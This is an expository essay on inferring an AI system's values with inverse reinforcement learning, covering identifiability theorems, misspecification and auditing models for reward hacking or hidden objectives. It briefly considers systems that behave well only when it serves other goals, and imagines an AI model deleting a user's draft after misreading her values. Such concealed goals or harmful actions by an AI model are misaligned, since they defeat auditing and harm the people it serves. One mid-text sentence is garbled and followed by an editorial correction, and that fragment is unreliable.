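# Scalar reward inference and its alternatives for understanding what an AI system values

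## Reward functions, behaviour and what it means to infer values

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. It usually produces a reward function, a rule that gives one number to each step the agent takes. The method chooses this function so that the agent's behaviour looks like an attempt to collect high numbers. Researchers first used IRL to study people and animals and to teach robots by example. Some now apply it to AI systems, especially language models, to find out what those systems value.

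*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) describes a thought experiment in which an agent learns to find its way through mazes. In training, it earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door is red. An observer could explain everything the trained agent does in these mazes equally well by supposing that it wants doors or that it wants red things. The two explanations lead to different predictions only in a maze with a blue door and a red object that is not a door, and the training mazes don't determine which object the agent will go to. Experimenters have since trained agents with the same sort of ambiguity in a video game called CoinRun.

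Both accounts of the maze agent are scalar reward functions, which reduce the agent's concerns to a single number per step. More observation might show whether the agent values doors or red things, but a scalar reward function could still be the wrong way to describe it. The agent might seek doors in some mazes and red things in others. It might refuse certain corridors regardless of where they lead, or be mistaken about where the doors are. The question is therefore when a single reward function is the right thing to look for in an AI system, when something with more structure would do better, and when the simpler target is good enough.

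### The parts of the problem

In a simple example, an agent starts at a junction near a door. A state is a situation the agent can be in, and here there are three: at the junction, in the side corridor and at the door. An action is a move available in a state. From the junction, the agent can push a sticky gate directly in front of the door, or take the corridor, which always reaches the door in two steps. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. Here, a push opens the gate and brings the agent to the door 40% of the time, and otherwise leaves it at the junction. A policy specifies how the agent acts in each state. The reward function gives 1 for the step that reaches the door and 0 for every other step.

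A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less. The return of a single run is R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ and so on, and a policy's expected return is the average over the runs it could produce. With γ = 0.9, the corridor is worth 0.9. The value V of pushing the gate until it opens satisfies V = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 × V, because a failed push uses up a step and leaves the agent where it started. This gives V ≈ 0.87, so the corridor is better. With γ = 0.5, the corridor is worth 0.5 and the gate about 0.57, so the gate is better, although the agent cares about the same thing in both cases.

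IRL infers a reward from a policy, or from a sample of the agent's runs, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward. As well as the agent's behaviour, the observer needs a model of the environment (the states, the transitions, the discounting) and a decision rule, which is an assumption about how the agent's values determine its actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe three decision rules as standard. Under the simplest, the agent always takes a best action. Under Boltzmann rationality, it takes better actions more often, and the odds of choosing one action over another grow exponentially with the difference in their values. Under maximal causal entropy, it maximises its return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

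At the junction, the same values lead to different behaviour under different decision rules. With γ = 0.9, taking the corridor is worth 0.900, and pushing the gate once and then acting optimally is worth 0.886. A perfect maximiser always takes the corridor, while a Boltzmann-rational agent takes it with odds of e^(0.014β) to one, where β sets how sharply its choices follow the values. Those odds are about four to one at β = 100 and barely better than even at β = 10.

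A mistake in any ingredient distorts the inferred reward. Suppose the agent discounts at 0.9 and takes the corridor, while the observer assumes it discounts at 0.5. With a discount of 0.5, a perfect maximiser who cared only about the door would push the gate. The observer can still explain the agent's choice by inferring a bonus of 0.08 for entering a corridor, which is enough to fit the behaviour even though the agent doesn't value corridors.

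### From economics to language models

The idea of inferring values from behaviour is older than machine learning. Economists who work with revealed preference infer people's preferences from their choices and represent them as a utility function, which assigns one number to each outcome. Representation theorems, the best known of which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's, seem to justify this step. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, these theorems show that a utility function can represent any preference ordering that obeys certain axioms of rationality. The theorems cannot establish whether a given agent obeys those axioms.

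Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem of inferring a reward function from the behaviour of an agent that acts over many steps. They wanted to help machines learn skills from experts and to work out what reward a natural system is optimising. A McGill University lecture on the subject (2024) includes foraging bees and singing birds among its examples, and says the approach presupposes that a reward function is the most succinct and transferable definition of a task. Ng and Russell already knew that many reward functions fit the same optimal behaviour. They used heuristics to choose among them, preferring a reward that separates the observed policy as far as possible from other policies.

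*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) then extended the method to a larger goal, proposing a formal definition of aligning a machine with human values. In its game, a human and a robot are both rewarded according to the human's reward function, which the robot does not know at the start. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most ambitious version, in which a machine learns an explicit utility function for what humans care about and then pursues it more capably than humans could. Its author doubts that this is the right aim but examines it under generous assumptions, such as that researchers could place a person in any simulated situation, with false memories to match, and see what the person does.

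Experimenters can almost routinely write the text that makes up a language model's situation and run the same model on thousands of variants, which no one can do with a person. This is a reason to expect inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to work better on AI systems than it has on people, though it doesn't resolve ambiguities that would remain even with unlimited data.

When IRL is applied to AI systems instead of humans, its purpose also changes from giving the machine our goals to checking which goals it has ended up with. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to use IRL to recover the reward that reinforcement learning had used to make language models' output less toxic. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single one, and offers this as a way to verify what a model is "actually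 optimizing". *IR$^3$* (2026), which reconstructs a model's implicit objective to find and repair reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the reward), notes that IRL has seen little use in auditing language models after training.

### Three meanings of "what the system values"

People use "what the system values" for several things that can differ. One is the training reward, the score used to train the system. Another is the reward function that best summarises what the finished system does. Hubinger and colleagues call this the behavioural objective and define it as whatever "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would recover, but this leaves open which decision rule perfect IRL assumes and how it chooses between reward functions that fit the behaviour equally well. A third is whatever inside the system produces the behaviour. If the system searches through possible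 plans for those that score well on a criterion it represents internally, Hubinger and colleagues call that criterion its mesa-objective. But the behaviour may instead come from a large collection of learned habits, in which case nothing inside the system deserves to be called an objective.

Their example of a bottle cap shows why a good fit is weak evidence of a goal. A cap keeps water in the bottle, and it perfectly maximises a reward function that gives 1 for doing what a bottle cap does and 0 for anything else. Almost anything can be fitted with a reward function in this way, so finding one that fits a system doesn't show that the system is pursuing it. A fit becomes informative when the function is much simpler than the behaviour it covers, or when it predicts behaviour that wasn't used in the fitting.

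In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues against identifying a trained system's goal with its training reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting the reward. On his account, reward reinforces behaviour during training by making certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. For example, if a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the presses strengthen the robot's tendency to spot rubbish, grab it and drop it in. If the robot has never acted in order to get the button pressed, the presses have not strengthened that motive.

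Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce agents that seek reward, because it selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent earns reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but humans mostly pursue other things. Some theorems guarantee convergence to a reward-maximising policy, but Turner thinks they don't show that real agents will seek reward, because they require far more exploration than any agent in the real world could survive.

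The argument about selection seems to me-independent theories of the network the sturdier part of this.

[Correction: the one-sentence paragraph above is garbled and should be deleted. The text continues here.]

Turner's argument about selection is stronger than his argument from reinforcement, because it needs no theory of what goes on inside a network. But if the data cannot favour reward-seeking over task-seeking, they cannot rule out reward-seeking either. The argument from reinforcement depends on the agent not already thinking about reward when reinforcement learning begins. That is doubtful for a language model, which has already been trained on a great deal of text about reward, and Turner says that he had not analysed such models. He limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods and grants that the choice of algorithm might matter. The writer gwern has argued that a broad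 range of algorithms do make reward the target, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post that asks for proofs or experiments on the point. Despite this dispute, the training reward is not automatically the trained system's goal, and anyone who claims that the two coincide in a particular system needs evidence from that system.

For language models, the instruction they receive in use is a further candidate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the training criterion, the deployment instruction and the objective that describes deployed behaviour, and says that anyone who reasons from a system's incentives should specify which decision criterion they are modelling.

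### What the answer is for

How much these distinctions matter depends on what one wants to do with the inferred values, and they matter least for imitation. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm that performs close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. Someone who wants to copy the maze agent in mazes with red doors can do equally well with either account of the agent.

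Skalse and Abate prove that, under each of the standard decision rules, ambiguity in the inferred reward does not affect predictions of an agent's behaviour in the environment the reward was inferred from. A record of the agent's past behaviour might predict it just as well, without referring to values.

A reward function should be most useful in new settings, where a record of past behaviour is not enough. For example, a record of what an agent did at red doors does not show what it will do at blue ones. But Skalse and Abate find that robust transfer to new environments cannot be guaranteed. This is a problem because transferability was a main reason for describing behaviour by rewards.

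Explaining or auditing an agent's motives requires still more. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good objectives as systems grow more capable, because a system with other objectives may behave well when that serves them. It also cautions that current evidence of deliberate scheming by AI systems is limited and often anecdotal. Even so, an auditor has to consider that two accounts of an agent's motives may agree on every case observed so far but differ on an important case that hasn't yet come up.

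Some researchers doubt that there is a fact about a system's values for an auditor to find. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that calling a system goal-directed only describes how well a formal model fits it, and that probing a network's internal states also relies on assumptions. This objection matters a good deal to an auditor who wants to know whether a system behaves well for the right reasons, but it hardly matters for prediction, which only requires a model that fits and keeps fitting.

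### Richer things to infer

There are several alternatives to a single reward function. The most cautious is a set of reward functions that includes every candidate that fits the data equally well. A list of objectives keeps separate numbers for goals such as speed and safety, without a fixed trade-off between them. Constraints rule out actions regardless of their reward. A reward machine lets the reward depend on what has already happened, which helps when the order of events matters, as in fetching a key before opening a door. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list reward machines among the alternatives, along with partial orders, which leave some pairs of outcomes unranked.

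A belief and preference pair separates what the agent wants from what it believes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) observes that reward functions often mix people's ultimate goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. A mixture of rankings explains inconsistent choices by assuming that the agent has several rankings and follows each one some of the time. With context-dependent preferences, the ranking changes with the situation, which for a language model includes the prompt and the persona, the character that the model takes on.

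## Proofs about what behaviour reveals when the decision rule is known

Suppose an observer knows an agent's exact policy, how its environment works, how it discounts future rewards, and which decision rule it follows. Even with all this information, which no real observer has, many reward functions would fit the agent's behaviour. Mathematicians can say exactly which ones, and this determines which questions a single inferred reward function can answer.

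The simplest reward function that fits any perfect maximiser gives 0 for every step. Every policy then earns the same total, so the observed one is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no sequence of experiments can rule this function out, and that no method can be guaranteed to detect it. An agent that cares about nothing may behave just like one that cares about something, so a method that always recognised indifference would misjudge some agents that are not indifferent. They therefore require a method to be right only about agents that have some preference. The problem is less serious for a Boltzmann-rational agent, which would choose uniformly at random if its rewards were all zero.

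### Two changes that leave behaviour alone

Other candidates are harder to dismiss. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that a change called potential shaping never affects which policies are optimal. To apply it, choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, called its potential, and replace the reward R for a step from s to s′ by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent now gains the discounted potential of each state it enters and loses the potential of each state it leaves. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The next step, discounted once, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), which cancels the γΦ(s₁) from the first step. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) is left, and γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero as the run goes on. Every run from the same starting state therefore loses the same amount, Φ(s₀), so comparisons between the agent's options don't change.

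In the junction example, γ = 0.9 and the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the door. If we give the corridor a potential of 0.5 and the other states a potential of 0, entering the corridor earns 0.45, and the step from the corridor to the door earns 0.5 instead of 1. The route is still worth 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, and the value of pushing the gate doesn't change either. Someone who took the new rewards literally would conclude that the agent values entering the corridor for its own sake and only moderately values reaching the door, and nothing the agent does in this environment could show that they were wrong.

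The other change raises the reward for one possible next state and lowers it for another so that the probability-weighted average stays the same. An agent has to choose an action before it knows which state will follow, so only this average affects its choice. Skalse and Abate call this change S′-redistribution, after the symbol for the next state.

For example, suppose a bet leads to X or Y with probability 0.5 each, while a safe option gives a reward of 0.8. The X-reward function gives 2 at X and 0 at Y, and the Y-reward function gives 0 at X and 2 at Y. The bet is worth 1 under both, so under either one a perfect maximiser takes it, and a Boltzmann-rational agent takes it with odds of e^(0.2β) to one. If X becomes 90% likely, the bet is worth 1.8 under the X-reward and 0.2 under the Y-reward, so an agent with the X-reward keeps betting and an agent with the Y-reward switches to the safe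 option. An observer who had seen only choices at even odds could not have known which would happen, however many choices they had seen.

### What each decision rule gives away

Perfect maximisers reveal the least about their rewards. If an agent always takes the corridor, the observer learns that the corridor is better than the gate but not by how much. Skalse and Abate show that optimal behaviour stays the same if one assigns any new values to the states and then adjusts the rewards in any way that keeps the same actions best. The observer can therefore identify the optimal policies but usually not how the agent ranks the others. With one state and three actions, for instance, an agent that always chooses the first action does not reveal how it ranks the other two. Optimal behaviour is guaranteed to reveal the full ranking only when there is a single state with two actions.

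The observer learns even less when actions tie. If two actions are equally good and the agent always takes the same one, the observer can't tell that the other is just as good, and so can't even recover the full set of optimal policies.

Noisy agents reveal more than optimal ones because their mistakes carry information. Under Boltzmann rationality, the logarithm of the odds between two actions equals β times the difference in their values. An observer who knows β can therefore calculate exactly how much better or worse each action is than the others in the same state. The observer can't determine the overall level of value in each state, which leaves one free number per state. Changing these numbers is equivalent to potential shaping. The observer also can't determine how an action's average reward is divided among the states it might lead to. Changing that division is called redistribution.

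Skalse and Abate prove that these are the only two gaps, and that the same is true for agents that maximise causal entropy. Since neither change affects how policies compare in the original environment, the observer can recover the complete ranking of policies there. In this case a single reward function is enough, and any compatible one will do.

This suggests that, in general, ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer. They all give the same prediction for the choice between the safe option and the bet at even odds, but they give different answers about whether the agent prefers X to Y and whether it likes corridors.

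The same ambiguity makes it hard to compare reward functions, such as an inferred reward and the training reward in an audit. Comparing them number by number is misleading, because multiplying a reward function by a hundred changes its values greatly without changing how it ranks policies. A reward function with tiny values is also numerically close to its negative, even though the two rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate propose a family of distances called STARC metrics, which remove the effects of shaping and redistribution, rescale what remains to a standard size, and then measure the difference. In the version they mostly use, 0 means that two functions rank policies identically and 1 is the distance between exact opposites. The distance also gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from optimising one reward function in place of the other.

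### New dynamics and new discounts

The ranking is only guaranteed in the environment where the observer watched the agent. Skalse and Abate prove that, for all three standard decision rules, any change to the transition probabilities, however small, removes the guarantee. For any true reward, some reward function fits the agent's old behaviour perfectly but ranks policies very differently in the new environment. The distance between functions that fit equally well can reach the maximum of 1.

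They give the example of an agent on a slippery grid. When it steps right, it moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each of these moves has the same average as a reward of −1 for moving straight and 2 for either diagonal. If the floor dries out, so that the agent always moves straight, stepping right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

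The theorem covers arbitrarily small changes, but these are usually less of a concern than large ones. If the chance of X rises from 50% to 51%, the bet is worth 1.02 under the X-reward and 0.98 under the Y-reward, and both agents still take it. For their behaviour to differ at 51%, the rewards must be far larger, such as 51 at one outcome and −49 at the other. The bet is then worth 2 if the 51 is at X and 0 if it is at Y. Such rewards fit the behaviour at 50%, but an observer who can put sensible limits on the size of rewards can exclude them. Large changes, such as a rise from 50% to 90%, are a problem even with modest rewards.

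The observer can face the same problem even when rewards depend only on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate note that under this restriction no two candidates differ by redistribution, so their theorem about changed dynamics no longer applies. But suppose the agent in the betting example collects its payoff when it leaves X or Y instead of when it arrives. The payoff now depends only on the current state, and the two candidates still give the bet the same value at even odds and different values at 90%.

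Potential shaping is safer when the dynamics change, because the shaping terms cancel along a run whatever the probabilities are. If someone oils the gate so that it opens 90% of the time, pushing it becomes worth about 0.99. The agent then switches from the corridor to the gate whether it has the original reward or the one with the corridor bonus.

Shaping can change the agent's choice when the discount changes, because the potentials cancel only if the γ in the shaping formula matches the γ the agent uses. With γ = 0.5 and the original reward, the agent pushes the gate, which is worth about 0.57. Under the shaped reward, the corridor is worth 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70, so the agent takes the corridor. Skalse and Abate prove that every change of discount carries this risk, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. Here too, a very small change alters the agent's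 choice only if the potentials are large.

### Learning more by changing the environment

An experimenter can use this sensitivity to eliminate some candidates, by watching the agent in two environments where candidates that look alike in one lead to different behaviour in the other. Suppose the bet pays an unknown amount a at X and 2 − a at Y. At even odds, it is worth 1 whatever a is. When X has a 90% chance, it is worth 0.2 + 0.8a, so a perfect maximiser that prefers it to the safe 0.8 must have an a of at least 0.75. If the agent were Boltzmann-rational with a known β, the probability that it takes the bet at these odds would determine a exactly.

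Amin and Singh develop this idea for perfect maximisers whose rewards depend only on the state they are in. They separate two reasons why the data don't determine the reward. The first is that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes behaviour in any environment, so these differences can safely be ignored. The second is that the experiment was not informative enough, which better experiments can resolve.

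In their most optimistic setting, the experimenter can rewire the environment at will. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. Its choices show which state in each pair has the higher reward, which halves the number of candidates for the best state. Repeating this leaves just one, and the same procedure finds the worst state. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there permanently and taking a gamble that leads permanently to either the best or the worst state. The odds at which the agent is indifferent give the state's reward on a scale from worst to best. The experimenter can search for these odds in all the states at once, halving the uncertainty with each adjustment.

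The number of environments this takes grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the acceptable error. For 100 states and an error of 1% of the scale, about 20 environments are enough.

These are strong assumptions. The agent has to understand each new environment and act optimally in it. Rewards must also depend only on states. If they could depend on transitions between states, no change to the dynamics could rule out potential shaping. Amin and Singh think it unrealistic that an experimenter could alter an environment arbitrarily, so they also consider one who must choose from a fixed set of environments. At each stage, their method picks the environment with the largest guaranteed reduction in the set of remaining reward functions. They prove that it needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments to get close to the best guarantee any method could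 offer.

They tested the method in simulated mazes on a 10 by 10 grid, where the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. An agent that always walks to square x by a shortest path might value only x, or it might also value a square y on the way. If new walls put x at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y, the experimenter learns that the agent values y and something about how much. With only one maze, the error on the worst-judged square averaged more than 5, even for the best of the many combinations of maze and selection rule they tried. They report that choosing several mazes by their method identified the rewards effectively.

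According to Skalse and Abate, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch also found that combining several environments reduces ambiguity for agents that maximise causal entropy.

### When the assumed decision rule is slightly wrong

So far the observer has known the true decision rule. Skalse and Abate also study misspecification, where the agent follows one rule and the observer assumes another. They call the assumed rule robust to this mistake if every reward function the observer might infer is equivalent to the true one.

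An observer who assumes perfect maximisation can infer what is optimal only from the actions the agent takes, so if the agent departs from its best actions anywhere, the observer draws the wrong conclusion.

Assuming Boltzmann rationality leaves more room for error, but how much depends on what the observer wants to know. If they want only the optimal policies, it is enough that the agent takes every action sometimes and its best actions most often. If they want the full ranking of policies, they can be wrong only about β, which changes just the scale of the inferred reward. Similarly, for agents that maximise causal entropy, the only mistake that leaves the ranking intact is about how much weight the agent puts on unpredictability.

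Mistaking one kind of noise for another can therefore mislead an observer. An agent that maximises causal entropy may take a worse action more often than the best one, because it favours plans that tolerate later mistakes. For example, it may choose a direct train more often than a slightly faster route on which it could miss a connection. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality would infer that it dislikes changing trains.

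Mistakes about the discount factor or the transition probabilities are worse. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard decision rules is robust to them. Even a tiny mistake can leave the inferred reward about 0.5 from the true one, on the scale where exact opposites are 1 apart. They find the discounting result surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

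The theorems rule out a guarantee for IRL, but they don't show that large errors are typical in practice. They rest on the same ambiguity as before, so when the mistake about the decision rule is small, the badly wrong reward functions are again ones with very large hidden stakes. Skalse and Abate reply that the result doesn't depend on the agent having an unusual reward, because every true reward has misleading counterparts. That is correct, but the large error occurs only if a method selects one of those counterparts, and a method that favours simple or modest rewards may rarely do so. Skalse and Abate accept that assumptions about both the true reward and the method could restore some guarantees, and leave most of that work to others. They also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, who found that a wrong decision rule can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors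 shrink as the rule becomes more accurate.

Another of their theorems, which is easier to set aside, shows that small errors in the observed policy can turn the inferred reward into the opposite of the true one if the decision rule is continuous, as Boltzmann rationality is. Such errors can come from having only a limited sample of the agent's behaviour. The proof relies on rewards very close to zero, so the problem doesn't arise for an agent with clear preferences. An agent with tiny rewards behaves almost at random, and so does an agent with the opposite tiny rewards, so a little noise is enough to make one look like the other.

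### Agents that do not discount exponentially

The standard decision rules all assume exponential discounting, under which a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ. A lot of evidence suggests that hyperbolic discounting, with a weight of 1/(1 + kt), describes people and other animals better. An agent could also give full weight to rewards within n steps and none to later ones, which naturally describes a program that plans a fixed number of moves ahead. Only exponential discounting ensures that an agent's preferences between future plans never reverse merely because time has passed.

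*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) uses a gym membership to illustrate how an agent's preference can reverse over time. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits 30. The agent can go home before or after buying, for a reward of 0. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, the plan to buy, exercise and enjoy the benefits is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent prefers it to going home. Once it has bought the membership, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it prefers to go home.

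Such an agent's behaviour depends on how it handles its own changes of mind. If it sticks to its plan, it exercises. If it decides afresh at each step, it buys the membership and then goes home. If it foresees that it would go home, it never buys the membership. An observer who wrongly assumes exponential discounting and sets the reward for going home to 0 can explain the agent that buys and then goes home only by supposing that it doesn't mind paying, or even enjoys it.

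Skalse and Abate show that even when the observer knows the right discount function, IRL generally can't learn enough about the reward of an agent with non-exponential discounting to identify the correct optimal policy. Under the standard decision rules, ambiguity affected the optimal policies only when the environment or the discount changed, except for the problem with ties. Here it can affect them even when the observer has the right model and neither has changed. Inferring the decision rule from the same behaviour as the reward introduces a further ambiguity, which needs separate proofs.

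### Keeping every reward that fits

One response is to keep every reward function compatible with the observed behaviour instead of choosing one. If the agent is a perfect maximiser, this set is easy to describe, because Ng and Russell showed that a policy is optimal exactly when the rewards satisfy a list of linear inequalities, each requiring the agent's chosen action to be at least as good as some alternative. Amin and Singh combine the inequalities from all the environments they have tried and put upper and lower limits on the rewards, which gives a region with flat sides that standard optimisation software can handle. Each new experiment can cut off part of this region, but the point where all rewards are zero always remains.

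In the betting example, suppose the observer has only seen choices at even odds and believes that a, the payoff at X, lies between 0 and 2. If the chance of X is between 40% and 60%, every compatible reward function makes the bet worth at least 0.8, so the observer can safely predict that the agent will take it. Outside that range the compatible functions give different answers, so the observer knows that the evidence is insufficient for a prediction. A method that returned only one function, with a payoff of 1 at both X and Y, would fit the same data but predict that the agent will bet at any odds, without showing where the evidence is insufficient.

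It is less clear how to act on a set. Suppose someone has to choose on the agent's behalf when X is 90% likely. The safe option guarantees 0.8, while the bet could be worth anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8. Someone who wants the best worst case should choose the safe option. But that could mean missing out on as much as 1.0, whereas the bet could fall short of the safe option by at most 0.6, so a person who wants to minimise the largest possible regret should bet. Both are reasonable ways to be cautious, and the set doesn't determine which to use. Without limits on a, the worst case would be an unlimited loss, and a cautious person would reject almost every uncertain option.

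A set is also only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. If the observer has the discount factor wrong, the set may not contain the true reward. The observer can allow for this by including every reward function that fits under some plausible discount factor, but the larger set supports fewer firm predictions. Skalse and Abate suggest using IRL algorithms built to cope with errors in the assumed dynamics, such as one by Viano and colleagues. They also suggest combining behaviour with other sources of data and planning on the assumption that the inferred reward may be wrong.

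A probability distribution over reward functions, like the one inferred in *The Alignment Auditor*, shows which candidates are more likely, which a plain set does not. But if two reward functions predict exactly the same behaviour, observing that behaviour can't change their relative probability, so any preference between them comes from what the observer believed beforehand. In the betting example, an observer who started out thinking the X-reward twice as likely as the Y-reward would still think so after seeing a million choices at even odds.

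## Proofs about agents whose beliefs and decision rule are unknown

Nobody can write down the decision rule of a person or a trained neural network, so an observer has to use the same behaviour to infer both what the agent values and how it turns those values into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot separate the two.

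### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann represent the decision rule as a planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, bias and error. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy if the planner returns that policy when given that reward function. They assume the observer knows the whole policy, so observing the agent further would provide no new information.

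The earlier agent that discounts at 0.9 and takes the corridor to the door might be a perfect maximiser that gets 1 for reaching the door. It might also be a perfect minimiser that gets −1 for reaching it. For the minimiser, the corridor is worth −0.9 and pushing the gate until it opens is worth about −0.87, so it takes the corridor, which has the lower value. Or the agent might care about nothing and have a built-in rule that sends it down the corridor.

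Changing the environment doesn't help to tell the agents apart. If someone oils the gate so that it opens 90% of the time, the maximiser and the minimiser both switch to the gate. An indifferent agent whose only rule was "take the corridor" would not switch, but its rule could also include "push the gate if it is oiled" and a suitable instruction for every other environment an experimenter might try.

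The first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the given policy. Behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function when the planner is unknown. Amin and Singh had attributed ambiguity to harmless rescaling and uninformative experiments. Better experiments can fix the second problem, but they can't resolve ambiguity about the planner.

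Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever a helper acting on the agent's behalf does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. Suppose one of two options is worth 1 and the other −1, and the helper doesn't know which is which. Picking one could lead to a loss of 2. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller expected loss.

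The ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of what the agent will do, because all compatible pairs of planner and reward give the same policy. A maximiser of R and a minimiser of −R can reasonably be treated as the same agent in two notations, as long as the planner and the reward are kept together. But an auditor who compares the inferred reward with the one the developers intended is looking at the reward alone, so the comparison is meaningful only once the auditor has settled on a planner.

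### Why simplicity does not select the right pair

Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. On this measure, the indifferent agent needs only a little more code than the door-seeking maximiser. Its reward is 0 everywhere, and its planner can contain the maximiser's program, run it and copy its choice instead of storing a separate rule for every environment.

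A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, is just as simple to describe. It reproduces any policy if the reward is 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else. Reversing the sign of this reward and making the planner minimise it gives another compatible pair. No compatible pair can have a description much shorter than the policy's, because running the planner on the reward produces the policy. These artificial pairs have descriptions only slightly longer than the policy's, so they are among the simplest available. The same reversal turns the correct pair, whatever it is, into a compatible pair of similar length with the opposite reward.

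The proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign or applying a planner take little code. The result would not hold in a language designed to abbreviate the correct planner-reward pair to a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that what makes a language reasonable is an open problem.

A bigger gap in the argument is that a pair can be among the simplest without being the simplest. A standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit of code. If the correct pair were the shortest, an artificial pair that needed 20 more bits would be about a million times less likely. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument therefore also depends on a reasonable pair for humans being much longer than the shortest one. They conjecture this but don't prove it.

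Some of their support for the conjecture is weak. They point out that human biases are intricate, that people in different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that people have found no simple way to separate values from mistakes after thousands of years of thought. But human behaviour is intricate too, so a long description of someone's values and biases could still be the shortest way to generate that person's behaviour.

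Their better argument is that a reasonable pair contains information that the policy lacks. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify how large this mistake is in each case. The artificial pairs imply either no mistakes or the same mistake at every step, either of which takes almost no code to specify. If the size of a person's mistakes can't be computed easily from their policy, a reasonable pair must be longer than the artificial ones.

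This seems plausible for humans but is less convincing for some machines. In a traditional chess program that searches for high-scoring moves, the search procedure and the scoring rule may well be the shortest description of how it plays. Simplicity could then favour the correct pair over the indifferent agent. But it would give little reason to prefer a program that maximises a score to one that minimises the score's negative, since their descriptions differ in length by at most a few symbols, and the difference depends on the language used.

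The argument from simplicity also fails under other measures of simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann find that the indifferent planner still does well when the program's running time is added to its length. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the pair with zero reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the pair with the greedy planner. Requiring the planner and reward to be equally complex rules out these extremes, but other artificial pairs could divide the complexity between planner and reward in any proportion.

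"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that the observer must add "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that they share such assumptions.

With these assumptions, a planner and a reward together can describe things that a reward alone can't. Suppose a manipulative advertisement leads someone to buy a product. An observer who always assumes rational choice has to conclude that the person wanted it. With a separate planner, the observer can say that the person's values stayed the same and that the advertisement made the person worse at pursuing them. Armstrong and Mindermann formalise this as putting a person in a situation where their own policy serves their reward badly.

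### Known utility and unknown beliefs

Mistaken beliefs are another reason for an agent to act against its own interests. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who allows only for random error can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. If the observer decides that the student overvalues short-term rewards, they may conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. An AI assistant that believed this might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

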